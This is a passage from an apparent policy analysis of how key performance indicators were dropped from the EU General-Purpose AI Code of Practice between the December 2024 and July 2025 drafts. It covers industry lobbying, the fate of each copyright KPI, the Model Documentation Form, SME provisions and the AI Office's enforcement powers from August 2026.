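Corporate Europe Observatory also found identical wording in papers by Google and Microsoft, which both wanted to make large-scale discrimination an optional risk. It concluded that the companies had coordinated. The joint position paper leaves little doubt about that, since one of its sentences on technical documentation appears word for word in Microsoft's paper. The burden-of-proof argument in the two papers is therefore better read as one shared position than as two independent ones.

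The providers' strongest leverage was that signing the Code was voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. About a week after the two companies' criticism, Virkkunen promised at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the Code would not create "any extra burden". KPIs are an obvious target for anyone who wants to reduce paperwork, though the promise was about the Code as a whole. The two groups' examples of successful lobbying are the weaker copyright duties and the downgrading of discrimination as a risk. They do not mention KPIs, and without the minutes outsiders cannot tell whether providers raised them at the workshops.

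The groups later took a related matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports their claim that two consultancies supporting the AI Office, Wavestone and Intellera, had a commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The survey forms used to collect feedback, including on KPIs, gave an Intellera address as the contact, and insiders told the groups that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. There is no evidence that the consultants altered or suppressed any comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

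Some of the lobbying came too late to affect the KPIs, because the chairs had already dropped them. The US government's letter against the Code became public in late April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* criticises the privileged access that a few leading US companies had in the last phase of the drafting.

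## The March 2025 removal and what replaced the indicators

The chairs published the third draft on 11 March 2025, less than three months after predicting that the KPIs would become more detailed. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) covers their removal in two sentences and gives no reason for it. It states that the draft "does not include KPIs and instead sharpened the reporting Commitments", and that stakeholders should not expect KPIs in the final Code.

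The drafters also removed the mention of KPIs from their drafting principles but otherwise changed little there. In December they had written that providers should understand how to meet the Measures, "tracked by KPIs as appropriate". In March they kept the sentence but cut that phrase.

The survey on the December draft had received 336 submissions. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) attributed the improvements in general to feedback on the December draft, but did not mention KPIs.

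The chairs of the systemic-risk part, Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues (2025), came closer to an explanation in notes on their changes, included in the safety section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Some stakeholders had found the commitment on responsibility for systemic risk too prescriptive, partly because they read the KPIs as compulsory, "which was not our intention in drafting". So these chairs, at least, thought that a signatory could miss a KPI and still comply.

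The drafters instead stated the goal of the commitment and listed several ways to reach it. For example, the draft presumes that a company has defined its responsibilities properly if it follows one of several recognised standards, such as ISO 31000 on risk management, or meets four listed criteria. This kept some of the practical value of a KPI, because a company could still look up what would be enough. The copyright section has no such presumptions.

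Another note does cite complaints from providers and others that the commitment for providers to assess their own safety frameworks would create too much paperwork. The chairs dropped the assessment of whether a company follows its framework but kept a general assessment of whether the framework is adequate, due every 12 months or after material changes, whichever comes first. This is close to what the providers' joint position paper had asked for. However, the note explains changes to one commitment on systemic risk and does not connect the complaints to the removal of KPIs from the whole Code.

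### Where the chairs sharpened reporting

Sixteen of the third draft's 18 commitments, including all the reporting commitments, apply only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The description "sharpened" best fits the reporting of serious incidents. A provider would have to send the AI Office a first report within two days if its model had led to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days after a serious cybersecurity incident. The limit was ten days for grave physical harm to a person, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for certain violations of fundamental rights. Updates would follow at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The chairs also extended the period for which providers would keep the relevant data from 12 to 36 months.

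The description is less convincing elsewhere. Samwald and colleagues wrote that they had mainly clarified when a provider must estimate its training compute under the commitment to notify the AI Office, and had otherwise made no major changes to that commitment. They also narrowed the commitment to publish safety frameworks and reports, so that it applied only where publication was necessary to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

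Neither of the two passages that might extend reporting to copyright and transparency clearly does so. In the preamble, all signatories "recognise the importance" of regularly reporting to the AI Office on how they implement the Code, but they do not commit to it. The notification commitment refers to the implementation of "this Code" as a whole, but it binds only providers of models with systemic risk, and its four Measures cover only safety frameworks, assessments of those frameworks, model safety reports and the notification of such models. A large provider could perhaps read the commitment as including copyright, but a start-up with an ordinary language model would not have to report regularly on anything.

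For copyright, then, the chairs removed sixteen KPIs without adding any reporting commitment in their place.

### What became of the sixteen copyright KPIs

In the copyright section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) reduced the eleven copyright Measures to six, numbered I.2.1 to I.2.6. They said they had incorporated features of some KPIs into the Measures, such as the single policy document, easily accessible information on the contact point, and the option to lodge complaints.

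The table shows what happened to each KPI in that draft and in the final Code of July 2025. The final Code's copyright text is Peukert and Castets-Renard's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025).

| December KPI | Evidence | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1.1 | Single approved policy document | Kept as a duty (I.2.1) | Kept, but without the approval |
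| 2.10.1 | Ban on infringing uses in the terms | Kept, except for open-source models (I.2.5) | Kept; open-source providers alert users in the documentation instead |
| 2.11.1 | Point of contact | Kept (I.2.6) | Kept |
| 2.11.2 | Complaints procedure and public notice | Partly kept: a way to complain and information about it, but no procedure (I.2.6) | As in March, plus a duty to act on complaints diligently and within a reasonable time |
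| 2.1.3 | Name of the responsible unit or people | Weakened: a duty to assign responsibility, but not to identify who has it (I.2.1) | As in March |
| 2.2.1 | Summary of the policy on the website | Weakened: only encouraged (I.2.1) | As in March |
| 2.6.1 | Names and purposes of crawlers | Weakened: reasonable measures to let rightsholders obtain information about crawlers (I.2.3) | Public information about crawlers |
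| 2.7.1 | Other rights reservations honoured, with start dates | Weakened: the same reasonable measures, no start dates (I.2.3) | Public information, no start dates |
| 2.8.1 | Website information on respect for rights reservations | Weakened: publication is only an example of how to inform rightsholders (I.2.3) | Publication required, with automatic notice of updates |
| 2.1.2 | Version history of the policy | Gone | Gone |
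| 2.3.1 | Assurances from third parties about datasets | Gone | Gone, along with the Measure |
| 2.3.2 | Own assessments of those datasets | Gone | Gone, along with the Measure |
| 2.4.1 | Steps to ensure lawful access | Gone | Gone |
| 2.5.1 | List of excluded piracy websites | Gone | Gone |
| 2.7.2 | Standard-setting meetings attended | Gone | Gone |
| 2.9.1 | Steps against overfitting | Gone as a separate record | Gone as a separate record |

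The March 2025 draft kept four KPIs at least partly as duties, weakened five and dropped seven. The copyright chairs gave three examples of what they moved, which is close to the full list. The draft also kept the ban on infringing uses, but that was already in the December Measure.

The March 2025 draft removed all five KPIs on internal records. A signatory's copyright policy still had to address every commitment in the copyright section, so the signatory would have to write something about piracy websites and memorised works. This preserved part of KPI 2.9.1, which had called for a description in the policy. But a policy mostly describes what a company intends to do, so it can't replace a record showing whether the company checked its datasets.

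How much each deletion matters depends on the Measure that remained. The December draft would have committed signatories to reasonable efforts to ensure lawful access, and without a record it would have been hard to tell what they had done. In March the chairs replaced this with a commitment not to circumvent technical barriers such as paywalls. Whether a crawler got around a paywall is a yes-or-no question, so the AI Office has less need for a record of the company's efforts.

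The rule on piracy websites changed in a similar way. Signatories no longer needed their own list, because the new Measure referred to domains that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area had recognised as piracy domains. An EU website was to link to the official lists. The AI Office can therefore apply the same standard to every provider, which it could not have done under KPI 2.5.1. However, official lists may miss new sites, and a provider's own list could have shown whether it had excluded them.

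The loss is greatest for third-party datasets. Under the March draft, signatories would make reasonable efforts to find out whether the crawlers that collected the material followed robots.txt. They no longer had to seek assurances about copyright, examine whether those assurances were plausible or analyse random samples. The March Measure covers only works taken from the internet, so it would not have applied if the data broker in the earlier example had scanned printed magazines. Under the December draft, the large provider would at least have had to keep its assessment of the archive.

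### The end of the SME exemptions

The seven SME exemptions in the copyright KPIs were removed with them. The remaining provision was a recital, an introductory statement that guides interpretation, under which compliance should be proportionate to a provider's size and capacities and take account of SMEs.

Small companies gained little from the change, and they lost the December draft's exemption from having to let rightsholders lodge complaints, because Measure I.2.6 applies to every signatory. Large companies gained much more, since they no longer had to keep the records that only SMEs had been excused from keeping. The two companies in the example would now have nearly identical duties, mainly because most of the large provider's extra duties were removed.

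This met one objection from the authors' and performers' organisations, which had warned that the exemptions would make some infringements by SMEs look permissible. But it did so by removing the evidence for everyone, which they had not asked for. It also avoided a legal difficulty, because the AI Act requires KPIs and reporting commitments to reflect differences in size, and the copyright section now had neither.

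The systemic-risk part still had some explicit rules for SMEs. For instance, a small company could assign oversight of systemic risk to one board member instead of a committee.

The recital is narrower in the final copyright chapter, where it applies to commitments "that require proportionate measures". The word "proportionate" appears in only one Measure, on technical safeguards against infringing output. A start-up could therefore cite its size when the AI Office assesses those safeguards, but it would have a weaker argument for publishing less about its crawlers.

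### The Model Documentation Form

There were no transparency KPIs to remove. In the transparency section of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) replaced Table 1 with a Model Documentation Form, which they described as user-friendly. Providers tick boxes, enter figures and write short descriptions, with recommended lengths of 20 to 300 words. Each item is marked with its intended recipients, and a planned button would produce a version for downstream providers containing only the information meant for them.

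Providers had asked for parameter bands instead of exact numbers, and the form has both. A provider enters the total to at least two significant figures, such as 73 billion, and also selects one of eight ranges:

- 1 to 500 million
- 500 million to 5 billion
- 5 to 15 billion
- 15 to 50 billion
- 50 to 100 billion
- 100 to 500 billion
- 500 billion to 1 trillion
- more than 1 trillion

A model with 73 billion parameters falls into the range from 50 to 100 billion, so the range is much less precise than the figure. The range is presumably for downstream providers, because the authorities would not need it if they had the figure. Model providers got their ranges, but only in addition to a slightly rounded total. They no longer had to state how many parameters are active when the model is in use, which had been a separate item in December.

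Providers had more success with other items. The form does not include the location of the hardware, which they had called a security risk, or the emissions from training. The December draft would have required them to describe all tests and their results, but the form includes evaluation results only for models with systemic risk. It also replaces the share of data from each source with boxes to tick, so a provider that took 95% of its data from web crawling and one that took 5% could tick the same box.

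The form also omits three items that mattered for copyright: the names crawlers use to identify themselves, how they follow robots.txt, and any methods for dealing with copyrighted material in the data. Providers could still mention these in the field on how they obtained and selected their data, and the form includes a question about how they got the rights to any previously acquired data.

The transparency section became stricter in one respect, because providers would keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after withdrawing the model from the market. In the same draft, the copyright chairs dropped the version history of the copyright policy.

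Downstream providers would receive their information proactively, but the AI Office would receive its part only on request, so none of this amounts to regular reporting. The Office would have to state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it could ask only for items strictly necessary for its tasks or those of national authorities.

### Reactions and the final text

Complaints about complexity continued after the KPIs were dropped. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a position paper in the German lobby register, welcomes the closer match between the transparency section and the AI Act, but calls other provisions "overly complex", inflexible or beyond the Act's requirements. It warns that they would use up limited resources for risk management. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments about the December draft, which still contained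 KPIs.

The final Code came out more than two months late. Communia's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes the delay to pushback from several stakeholders. As the chairs had announced, the final Code included no KPIs.

The final text does, however, restore some of what the copyright section lost in March. Signatories commit to publishing information about their crawlers, the crawlers' robots.txt features and their other measures for respecting rights reservations, and to letting rightsholders subscribe to automatic notices of updates. The December draft mentioned a web feed only as an example of how to provide this information. The final text has no start dates, but rightsholders could compile a similar record from the date they subscribe.

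The chairs also strengthened some of the duties. Signatories commit to excluding piracy websites recognised by the authorities, whereas the March draft required only reasonable efforts. They must also put in place technical safeguards against infringing output and act on complaints in a "diligent, non-arbitrary manner". The duty on complaints roughly matches the standard KPI 2.11.2 had set for an internal procedure, and it now applies to SMEs too.

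The chairs removed the Measure on third-party datasets entirely. Copyright law still applies to such data, as Peukert and Castets-Renard note, so a publisher can sue a provider that trained on a pirated archive from a data broker. But the Code no longer commits the provider to asking the broker where the articles came from.

### The verdict on a Code without KPIs

In its opinion of 1 August 2025, the Commission accepted the Code without formal KPIs. According to the CADE Project, it considered the reporting commitments adequate "for current implementation", especially those on systemic risk. That reasoning is sound for the systemic-risk part of the Code. But the copyright chapter has no commitment to report to the AI Office, and the reasoning does not explain why copyright needs neither KPIs nor reports.

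The Commission also left room for KPIs to return. *EU Commission Confirms General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as Adequate Tool* (Werner, 2025) reports that the Commission encouraged using future versions of the Code to explore performance metrics and expand reporting over time. This is compatible with the chairs' decision, which ruled out KPIs only for the final text of 2025. The AI Office is expected to coordinate updates at least every two years, so the first would be due by about summer 2027.

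Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the AI Board approved the Code in the same week. The Board assessed the Code separately from the Commission, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined general-purpose artificial intelligence code of practice*, so the Commission's remarks do not show what the member states on the Board thought about KPIs.

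### Checking compliance since August 2026

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information, obtain access to models or order a recall from 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026, the AI Office had held these powers for only four months, and many older models were still in their transition period.

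The Code gives the AI Office little initial information about signatories' copyright policies. It has no template for reporting on a policy, and no Measure requires signatories to submit one. Publishing a summary is voluntary. The AI Office and rightsholders can compare what companies disclose about their crawlers and rights reservations, but the AI Office has to request any other information.

It can ask for the policy, and the provider must have one. But suppose it wants to know in 2027 how a provider selected the data for a model trained in late 2025. The Code obliges the provider to keep its policy up to date, but not to keep the version that applied at the time or any record of the checks it made. A careful provider will probably have both anyway, if only to defend itself in court, so the KPIs would have mattered most for less careful ones.
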